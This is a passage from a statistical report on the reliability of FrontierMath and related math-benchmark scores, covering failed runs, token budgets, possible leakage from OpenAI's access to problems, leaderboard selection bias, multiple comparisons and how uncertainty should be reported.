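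Far fewer errors can remain in the second version. GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in September 2026, so every stored answer has now matched at least one model's answer. A stored answer could still be wrong only if a model had made the same mistake as the mathematician who wrote the problem. Epoch AI had logged no further corrections by 17 November.

### Attempts that never finished

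Attempts by Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 that ended in technical failures generally counted as wrong. Epoch AI retried the failed Gemini 3 Pro attempts at least ten times before grading them, but it graded the failed Grok 4 attempts without retrying them because time was short. The table shows what each model's score would have been under different ways of handling these failures (author's arithmetic).

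| Model | Solved | Failed attempts | Failures counted as wrong | Failures left out | All failures solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 3 | 18.8% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 8 | 2.1% | 2.5% | 18.8% |

(For Grok 4, the last two columns assume that the problem it solved was not one of the eight.)

The possible range is 6.3 points for Gemini 3 Pro, slightly more than the standard error, and 16.7 points for Grok 4, eight times the standard error. But the top of each range is very unlikely. If the models had solved the missing problems at their usual rates, Gemini 3 Pro would have gained about 1.3 points and Grok 4 about 0.4 (author's arithmetic). For both models, the likely bias is much smaller than the uncertainty from chance.

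Leaving out runs that fail to finish biases the score unless the failures are random. A timeout is more likely when a model thinks for a long time, and models probably think longest about hard problems, so leaving out those problems would make the score too high. Retrying has the same problem to a lesser degree, because a short attempt is more likely to finish than a long one.

Failures were also handled differently between models. Running GPT-5.2 Pro by hand after its timeouts, instead of marking the affected problems wrong, gives a better estimate of what the model can do, but its six-problem lead over Gemini 3 Pro is then a difference between scores obtained under different rules for failures.

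Epoch AI avoided this bias with DeepSeek-V3.2, another model with many server errors. It drew 100 problems at random from Tiers 1 to 3 and retried until all of them finished. The score's standard error is about 1.7 times what it would have been on all 290 problems (author's arithmetic), but no problem counts as wrong because of a server error. Tier 4 is too small for this method. A full rerun can also work. On the easier tiers, 21 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 290 attempts failed at first, and a later rerun had no such failures.

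### Tools and token budgets

A score depends on a model's scaffold as well as the model itself. In 2025 GPT-5, at medium effort, scored 25% on Tiers 1 to 3 with Epoch AI's usual limit of 100,000 tokens and 29%, or about 12 more problems, with ten times as many tokens. If both figures came from single runs, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 30. But the 32 later runs with the larger budget also averaged 29%, which puts the 25% run about three standard deviations below that average (author's arithmetic), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

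The old token limit also doesn't fully explain GPT-5's result. GPT-5 had exceeded it on only 3% of the problems, about nine of the 290, and solving all nine would not account for 12. The prompt states the limit, so GPT-5 may have worked longer on other problems when the limit was higher. Chance may explain the rest.

Four points on Tier 4 would be about two problems, well within the standard error of most scores. But the effect doesn't average out across models, because when Epoch AI raised the budget in November 2025, it reran only some recent models that had scored well. Comparing one of these with an older model that kept its small-budget score tends to exaggerate the progress between them.

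Web search can change what a solved problem shows about a model, as well as how many problems the model solves. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently using a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch AI reports that the mathematician who wrote the problem hadn't known about the preprint. Epoch AI allows such searches because using the literature is part of research, but a model without a search tool would have faced a harder problem for the same point.

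### Two scores for o3-mini

The largest known difference between two FrontierMath scores for the same model is for o3-mini, which OpenAI released in early 2025. OpenAI reported, in figures it called provisional, that the model solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt at high effort with a Python tool. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong post, notes that Epoch AI measured 11%. The 21-point gap is more than five times its standard error (author's arithmetic) and almost three times the largest standard error that a Tier 4 score can have.

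Epoch AI suggests that the gap between its result and OpenAI's may arise because OpenAI used a more powerful scaffold, let the model think for longer, or tested it on different problems. OpenAI used 180 problems from an earlier edition, while Epoch AI's private set had 290. Access to Python can't explain the gap, because Epoch AI's scaffold also provides it.

The different sets can explain only part of the gap. In Epoch AI's test, o3-mini solved about 32 problems (11% of 290). Even if the 180 problems were all part of the larger set and included all 32 of these, o3-mini's score on the 180 would have been only about 18% (author's arithmetic). Something else must account for the remaining 14 points.

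Longer thinking is the best-supported candidate. According to the post, Elliot Glazer, a co-author of the original FrontierMath announcement, said that OpenAI had given the model far more reasoning time than users could get. He added that the model often used this time to catch and correct its own mistakes.

Both numbers can be right because they describe different systems. OpenAI's figure shows what the model could do with resources that only OpenAI had, while Epoch AI's is closer to what a customer would have got. Comparing one company's 32% with another company's score on Epoch AI's scaffold would mix these two kinds of measurement, and repeating the runs would not reveal the mistake.

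### Problems that OpenAI could see

OpenAI's access to 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems is another possible source of bias. According to Digital Applied, a verbal agreement barred the company from training on FrontierMath. A company could keep such an agreement and still benefit from access by choosing between model versions by their scores on the problems it can see. If access had given an OpenAI model three more correct answers, its score would have risen by 6.3 points, about one standard error (author's arithmetic).

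The 20 problems that Epoch AI held back offer a check. If a model had benefited from access, it should do better on the 28 visible problems than on the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems across its two runs, and Epoch AI reports that five of them were held back. By chance, 3.3 of the eight would be expected among the held-back problems. The probability that at least five of eight problems drawn at random from the 48 belong to the 20 is:

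$$\sum_{i=5}^{8}\frac{\binom{20}{i}\binom{28}{8-i}}{\binom{48}{8}}=0.18$$

This is a one-sided p-value for the hypothesis that GPT-5 Pro does better on the held-back problems, and it is too high to be convincing. Leakage would instead make the model do better on the visible problems. The one-sided p-value in that direction is 0.96 (author's arithmetic), so the result shows no sign of leakage.

But the check had little chance of detecting an advantage on visible problems. With eight solved problems, the p-value would have been below 0.05 only if all eight were visible. Seven of eight would have given 0.07. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15, of which at least 12 would have needed to be visible. For models that solve about a third of the tier, visibility would need to raise the solve rate by nearly 40 percentage points for such a test to detect the effect 80% of the time (author's arithmetic). Large-scale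 memorization of the answers might produce an effect that large, but a few remembered solutions would not.

GPT-5.2 Pro's split of five visible problems and ten held-back ones gives a two-sided p-value of 0.027, in the opposite direction from what leakage would produce (author's arithmetic). Epoch AI accurately described this as "no evidence of over-fitting", but it is not evidence that there was none. If the held-back problems are easier, as this result suggests, the difference in difficulty could hide a moderate advantage on the visible ones.

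Testing a model from a company without access would help separate the two explanations. Suppose a Google model solved half of the held-back problems, as GPT-5.2 Pro did, but only 5% of the visible ones. GPT-5.2 Pro's 18% on the visible problems would then look suspicious. If the Google model also solved 18% of them, a difference in difficulty would be enough to explain the split. With so few problems, this comparison could detect only a large advantage from access.

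Tiers 1 to 3 have more problems but weaker protection against leakage. OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems in these tiers and the solutions to 237, so Epoch AI holds back only 53 solutions. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. This time the gap is in the direction that leakage would produce. Epoch AI calls it not significant, and the p-value is about 0.17. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −4 to 25 points (author's arithmetic), which is consistent with either no advantage or a large one.

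## How scores and rankings should be reported

Most readers see benchmark scores in a ranked list and look first at the top. But the intervals and tests described so far assume that someone chose the model before seeing its score. Readers single out the top model because it scored high, so its score is more likely to be too high than too low.

### Why the top score is too high

Suppose ten models would each solve 50% of all problems like Tier 4's original 48. Each score has a standard error of 7.2 points, so the scores would differ by chance and the luckiest model would lead. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the models' errors were independent, the leader would score about 61%, which is 11 points above its true rate (author's arithmetic).

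Because all the models on a leaderboard attempt the same problems, their errors are correlated. An easy set raises all ten scores together and doesn't affect which model leads. Only the remaining variation matters, so the leader's average excess is:

$$d\cdot SE\cdot\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Here *ρ* is the correlation between two models' scores, and *d* is the average highest value among draws from a standard bell curve, with one draw per model. The value of *d* is 0.56 for two models, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. Wang's rule for paired gaps implies a correlation of about 0.5, which lowers the excess for ten models from 11 points to 8. At that correlation, the excess would be 3 points for two equal models and 9.5 for twenty (author's arithmetic).

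Real models differ in ability. When one is much better than the rest, luck rarely determines which model scores highest, and the excess is small. The excess is largest when several models have similar ability.

Companies can produce the same bias when they choose which result to publish. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra gives the best result across several effort settings. If a model solved about half of 48 problems at each of four equally good settings, and half the variance in its scores came from differences between runs, choosing the best score would add about 5 percentage points (author's arithmetic).

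If a score of 100% is wrong, it can only be too high. In a list of 26 models compiled from Epoch AI's data download, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol ranks first on the second version of Tier 4 with 100% (all 41 private problems). The Wilson interval for that score extends down to 91%.

Rerunning the top-ranked model gives a score that wasn't selected for being high. For instance, GPT-5 Pro's record of six problems held up in Epoch AI's second run. But a rerun can't correct for a set of problems that happens to suit that model.

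Selection can also make scores too low. MathArena, which tests models on mathematics, created its 12-problem Apex set in August 2025. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), it consists of competition problems that every model tested at the time had failed. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in five fails four times in a row 41% of the time (author's arithmetic), so some of those failures may have been bad luck. Comparing the old failures with a later model's score would exaggerate progress. Rerunning the older models would correct for their bad luck, but the set would still contain problems chosen because those models found them hard.

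### Testing many pairs of models

Comparing every pair in a list of ten models takes 45 tests. If all ten were equally good and each test had a 5% false alarm rate, about two pairs would look significant on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so each pair would need a p-value below 0.0011. With one run per model, reaching that threshold requires a lead of at least 11 problems, or 23 points on the original Tier 4 set, even if the trailing model solved nothing that the leader missed (author's arithmetic).

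Holm's method gives the same protection and is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Shaffer's method also uses the logical connections between pairs. Among three models, once a test has shown that A and B differ, C can't be equal to both, so at most one of the two remaining pairs can be a true tie. An evaluator can then test each remaining pair at the full 5% level.

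Arawjo considers the simplest corrections for multiple comparisons too strict for models tested on the same items, because their results are strongly correlated. He recommends Shaffer's method or, if the set has at least 30 items, the Romano-Wolf method, which uses resampling to account for the correlation.

Whether a correction for multiple comparisons is necessary depends on the claim. Anyone who searches all 45 pairs for a significant gap needs one. Chance is less likely to produce a claim that the leader is the best model, because the leader must significantly beat every rival, including the runner-up. If ten models were equally good, an ordinary test would find a significant gap between the top two in only about one leaderboard in a thousand. The risk is highest, at the usual 5%, when two equally good models are far ahead of the rest (author's arithmetic).

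### Ranks with ties

*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) uses pairwise tests to give each model a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are significantly better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. The paper uses a paired t-test for each pair of models and applies Holm's correction to the tests involving each model. With a few dozen right-or-wrong results, the exact sign test would be safer than the t-test.

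On Tier 4, these ranges can be wide. parse.bot's *epoch.ai API*, a third-party interface to Epoch AI's data, lists a score of 39.6% for GPT-5.5 Pro on the first version, or 19 of 48 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 and GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15. The largest gap among the three is four problems, which is too small for single runs to show that any one model is better than another. In a ranking of just these three, each could be anywhere from first to third.

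A common shortcut is to resample the results many times and record each model's rank in every resample. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, intervals built this way contained the true ranks 98% of the time when there were no ties, but only 66% of the time when there were. Their own method stayed at 98% or above. Resampling starts from the observed scores, so a model that got ahead by luck tends to stay ahead. FrontierMat's report that GPT-6 Astra ranked first in 97% of resamples therefore warrants caution, because that figure is not the probability that Astra is the best of the five models.

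Neuhof and Benjamini's guarantee applies to each model separately. They warn that it isn't strong enough for someone who picks a model because of its rank, as most leaderboard readers do.

Hariri and colleagues also allow models to tie. They ranked 20 models on four mathematics competitions after running each model 80 times. After accounting for uncertainty, they found only 11 distinct ranks on AIME 2025, 13 on AIME 2024 and 14 on each of the other two competitions. Five models shared fifth place on AIME 2025. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking ranked first alone on all four competitions.

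These rankings need careful reading. Hariri and colleagues don't skip rank numbers after a tie, so the last-place model on AIME 2025 has rank 11 rather than 20. They also compare only neighbouring models, so a chain of small gaps can give two clearly different models the same rank.

The intervals include only run-to-run variation, so with 80 runs they are narrow. The choice of competition matters much more for some models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at medium effort had the third-highest average on HMMT 2025 but only the twelfth-highest on BrUMO 2025. The narrow interval around its HMMT average does not account for this difference. Qwen3-30B's four first places are more convincing because they come from four different sets of problems.

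### The overlap rule

Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap. This rule is easy to apply to a chart and prevents many unjustified claims, but it is much stricter than directly testing the difference between the scores. For independent scores, it in effect requires a p-value below about 0.006.

For their ranking table, the researchers test the gap between two neighbouring models directly and treat the models as different if the gap exceeds 1.645 standard errors, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.10. The rule in the text and the rule behind the table can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair.

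On a small benchmark, the overlap rule would miss most real differences. Suppose one model would solve 60% of problems like Tier 4's and another 40%, and their results are correlated as Wang's rule predicts. With one run each on 48 problems, the exact paired test would detect the difference about 70% of the time, but the overlap rule only about one time in seven (author's arithmetic). Non-overlapping intervals are good evidence of a difference, but when intervals overlap, reports should use a paired test rather than declare the models tied.

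### Where the recommendations conflict

The main published recommendations differ in what they ask evaluators to report.

| Source | With each score | With each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | Number of problems and standard error | Paired difference, its standard error, 95% interval and correlation |
| Bowyer and colleagues | Wilson or Bayesian interval | Bayesian interval for the difference |
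| Wang | Results on each problem, ideally from several attempts | Paired standard errors for all pairs, split by source of variance |
| Hariri and colleagues | Average over runs with a Bayesian interval, instead of pass@k | No winner if the intervals overlap |
| Arawjo | 95% interval, using Wilson for right-or-wrong results | Interval for the difference, corrected p-value and groups of tied models |

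Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses below each score, but a count such as "9 of 48" is more useful when each problem is attempted once and marked right or wrong. The count gives the score and the number of problems, which are all a reader needs to calculate the standard error or a Wilson interval. Wang criticizes the report on Meta's Llama 3 models for error bars that could be calculated this way and so added no information beyond the scores.

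If papers report the correlation between two models' scores, as Miller asks, readers can combine it with the two standard errors to calculate the standard error of the paired gap. They can also use it to check published results. Miller illustrates his format with two invented models, whose HumanEval scores have standard errors of 3.2 and 3.0 points and a correlation of 0.64. These figures imply a standard error of 2.6 points for the gap (this report's calculation), but his table shows 2.1. The gap is not significant with either figure.

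Arawjo agrees that evaluators should report standard errors. But in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026), he argues against drawing them as error bars, because readers assume such a bar almost certainly contains the true value. For charts, he recommends clearly labeled 95% intervals. He also suggests drawing each interval as a solid block that fades out towards the limits of the 99% and 99.9% intervals, so that readers don't see its end as a sharp boundary.

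But error bars sized for a single score are usually the wrong length for comparing two. If two independent scores have equal standard errors, 83% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of 0.05. If the models attempted the same problems and follow Wang's rule, the bars should show 67% intervals, which extend almost exactly one standard error on each side (author's arithmetic). Epoch AI's short bars are therefore roughly the right length for comparing two models, but they make each score look too certain. Arawjo's 95% bars suit single scores but, as he acknowledges, make visual comparisons too strict. He thinks some extra caution is justified because benchmarks are imperfect measures of ability.

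Even a well-chosen bar length works only on average. Wang points out that two similar models can differ greatly from a third, which makes the gap between the similar pair much less noisy than either one's gap with the third. A single bar per model can't represent both levels of noise. A chart can show 95% intervals for the scores, but the uncertainty of each comparison should be reported separately.

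Another disagreement concerns what an interval should cover. Hariri and colleagues cite Bowyer and colleagues in support of Bayesian intervals on small sets of problems, but their own interval covers only repeated attempts at the existing problems, while Bowyer and colleagues' interval for a single score covers other problems of the same kind. If a table labelled both "95% interval", readers would assume they meant the same thing.

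There is also a technical dispute about intervals for the gap between two models. In Arawjo's simulations, a simple formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method, controlled false alarms better and ran much faster. With *b* problems solved only by model A and *c* solved only by model B, the formula adds one to each count and two to the number of problems:

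$$\tilde b=\frac{b+1}{n+2},\qquad \tilde c=\frac{c+1}{n+2}$$

$$\tilde b-\tilde c\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde b+\tilde c-(\tilde b-\tilde c)^2}{n+2}}$$

For a few dozen problems, the most useful figures to report are a count and a Wilson interval for each score, and the Bonett-Price interval and exact sign test for each comparison. Publishing per-problem results, as Wang requests, matters most, because without them nobody else can calculate *b* and *c*. A report can add pass@k when the question is what a model can solve with several attempts. Such statistics may not be worth printing when a benchmark has very few problems. Arawjo's software does not calculate any for fewer than 15 items, which would exclude MathArena's Apex and the ten problems of First Proof.

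### What evaluators publish now

Arawjo cites a survey of 445 benchmark papers in which only 16% contained statistics. *Do Repetitions Matter?* (2025) cites another survey, in which the share of language-model evaluation papers with statistical validation fell from 32.6% to 28.0%. The surveys cover different papers, so their figures aren't directly comparable. According to Arawjo, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and NIST, the US standards agency, have proposed guidelines under which evaluators would quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals.

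Epoch AI publishes more detail than most, including the number of problems in Tier 4, the full prompt, the token limits, the code and a log of changes. Its data also include a standard error for each score, such as 7.1 points for GPT-5.5 Pro's 39.6%. However, its benchmarking hub labels a bar of one standard error on each side a "confidence interval" without stating that the confidence level is only about 68%. The results would be clearer if they gave the number of problems solved instead of a percentage, and if they stated the number of runs. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on some easier benchmarks, but a Tier 4 score usually comes from one run.

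Reports should also give the number of failed attempts next to each score. Since November 2025, Epoch AI's settings have allowed up to 2% of the attempts in a run to fail without stopping the run. This limit is five attempts on the 290 private problems of the original Tiers 1 to 3. On Tier 4, a single failure exceeds it (author's arithmetic).

MathArena is more open because most of its problems are public. The leaderboard in *MathArena* (2025) gives each model's success rate on every problem over four attempts, so readers can see on which problems two models' results differ. The platform now publishes nearly all model outputs. *MathArena Platform*, a page from the Stanford research group AIMS, collects attempts by 68 models and agents on 1,414 items, with the original requests and full conversations.

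*Beyond Benchmarks* also acknowledges that MathArena's proof competitions, which have 6 to 12 problems, are too small for reliable comparisons between models. Other parts of the platform need more care. Its overall average includes scores for benchmarks on which a model was never run, estimated from other models' results. These estimates should be labelled wherever the average appears. MathArena also publishes its own scores only after trying to reproduce the developers' scores and explaining any discrepancy. This catches mistakes in its setup, but it could bias its results towards the developers' if it checks less carefully for errors when the scores agree.

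OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra gives Tier 4 scores only as percentages, so readers have to calculate that 97.6% means 40 of 41. OpenAI discloses that each figure is "the maximum at any effort", but readers would also need the number of settings tried to judge how large the resulting bias might be.

Anthropic gives the number of runs for at least one recent score. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Opus 5 at 91.3% on MathArena's June 2026 set of questions from new research papers, with 49 problems, four runs per problem, maximum effort and access to tools. That is 179 right answers in 196 attempts. A second configuration scored 90.8%, which is one fewer right answer. When the score is used to estimate performance on similar problems, its standard error is between 2 and 4 percentage points, depending on how consistently the model solved each problem (author's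 arithmetic).

Arawjo notes that Anthropic attributes the error bars on some other recent results to "bootstrap sampling within problems" but doesn't say whether they show a standard error or an interval. The phrase suggests that Anthropic resampled the answers to each problem and kept the problems fixed. If so, the bars cover only run-to-run variation. Google DeepMind published standard errors with the accuracy of its multi-agent mathematics system. Arawjo found only one report that used 95% intervals, from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

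### Sharing results without sharing problems

Tier 4's secrecy limits what Epoch AI can publish. Epoch AI's log viewer shows full transcripts for many benchmarks, but for FrontierMath it shows only those for the public problems. A transcript contains the problem statement and often the answer, so it has to stay as private as the problem.

A table of right and wrong answers would avoid this problem. Epoch AI could give each private problem a permanent code and publish a 1 or 0 for every attempt by every model. Outsiders could then run paired tests, estimate both kinds of variance and see which problems no longer separate models. Wang used this kind of data from other benchmarks for his large comparison.

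The codes would not be perfectly anonymous. News coverage named the author of the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, so readers could probably identify that row. OpenAI could match some codes to the problems it can see by comparing the rows with its own models' results. Neither kind of match would reveal a problem to anyone who doesn't already have it, although OpenAI might learn which of those problems its competitors can solve. Detailed subject labels would make identification easier, so broad ones would be safer.

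If even this seems too revealing, Epoch AI could publish only the number of problems that each pair of models both solved. Readers could calculate *b* and *c* from this number and the two models' totals. A list of 26 models would need 325 such numbers (author's arithmetic), none of them tied to a particular problem. The number for GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro would determine whether the p-value was 0.031, 0.070 or 0.109.

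Neither method would help outsiders find a wrong answer key. For that, Epoch AI still needs experts who can see the problems.

### A specimen report

The table shows what a full report of a score could look like, using GPT-5 Pro's Tier 4 results as an example because Epoch AI published the totals for both runs and for the two combined. The intervals, the standard deviation and the number of problems solved twice were calculated for this report.

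| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | FrontierMath Tier 4, first version, 48 private problems |
| Model | GPT-5 Pro |
| Runs | Two: one by hand in the ChatGPT web app with web search, one on Epoch AI's scaffold |
| Problems solved | 6 of 48 in each run |
| Pass@1 | 12.5% (12 of 96 attempts) |
| 95% interval for similar problems | 6% to 23% |
| Run-to-run standard deviation of one score | 2.9 points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.7) |
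| Solved twice, once, never | 4, 4 and 40 problems |
| Pass@2 | 8 of 48 (17%), 95% interval 9% to 30% |
| Solved at least once, by access | 3 of the 28 problems visible to OpenAI, 5 of the 20 held back |
| Failed attempts | None reported |
| Later corrections | One more problem credited in January 2026; 19 of the tier's 50 problems corrected or removed in June 2026 |

The pass@1 interval is approximate. It uses the Wilson formula with 59 results instead of 96, because 59 single attempts at different problems would give the same standard error as these two runs (author's arithmetic). Arawjo's software includes a Wilson interval for repeated runs, but he has not yet published tests of it.

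The fairest comparison is between GPT-5 Pro's web run and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, because Epoch AI ran both by hand in their web apps with a simple prompt, web search and code execution. Epoch AI didn't publish how many problems both models solved, but it reported that all models together had solved nine, including one that only GPT-5 Pro had solved. The two models must therefore have solved between two and five of the same problems (author's arithmetic).

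| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Problems solved | GPT-5 Pro 6 of 48, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think 5 of 48 |
| Solved by both | 2 to 5 |
| Solved only by GPT-5 Pro | 1 to 4 |
| Solved only by Deep Think | 0 to 3 |
| Difference | 2.1 points in favour of GPT-5 Pro |
| 95% interval for the difference | −5 to 9 points if they share five problems, −10 to 14 if they share two |
| Exact sign test | p = 1 in every case |
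| Models in the same test | Three, including Grok 4 Heavy; no correction could change a p-value of 1 |
| Minimum detectable difference | At least 13 points with 80% power |

The last row uses Wang's rule and slightly understates the gap the exact test requires (author's arithmetic). If Epoch AI published how many problems both models solved, each range for shared and unshared problems would become a single number, leaving only one interval for the difference.
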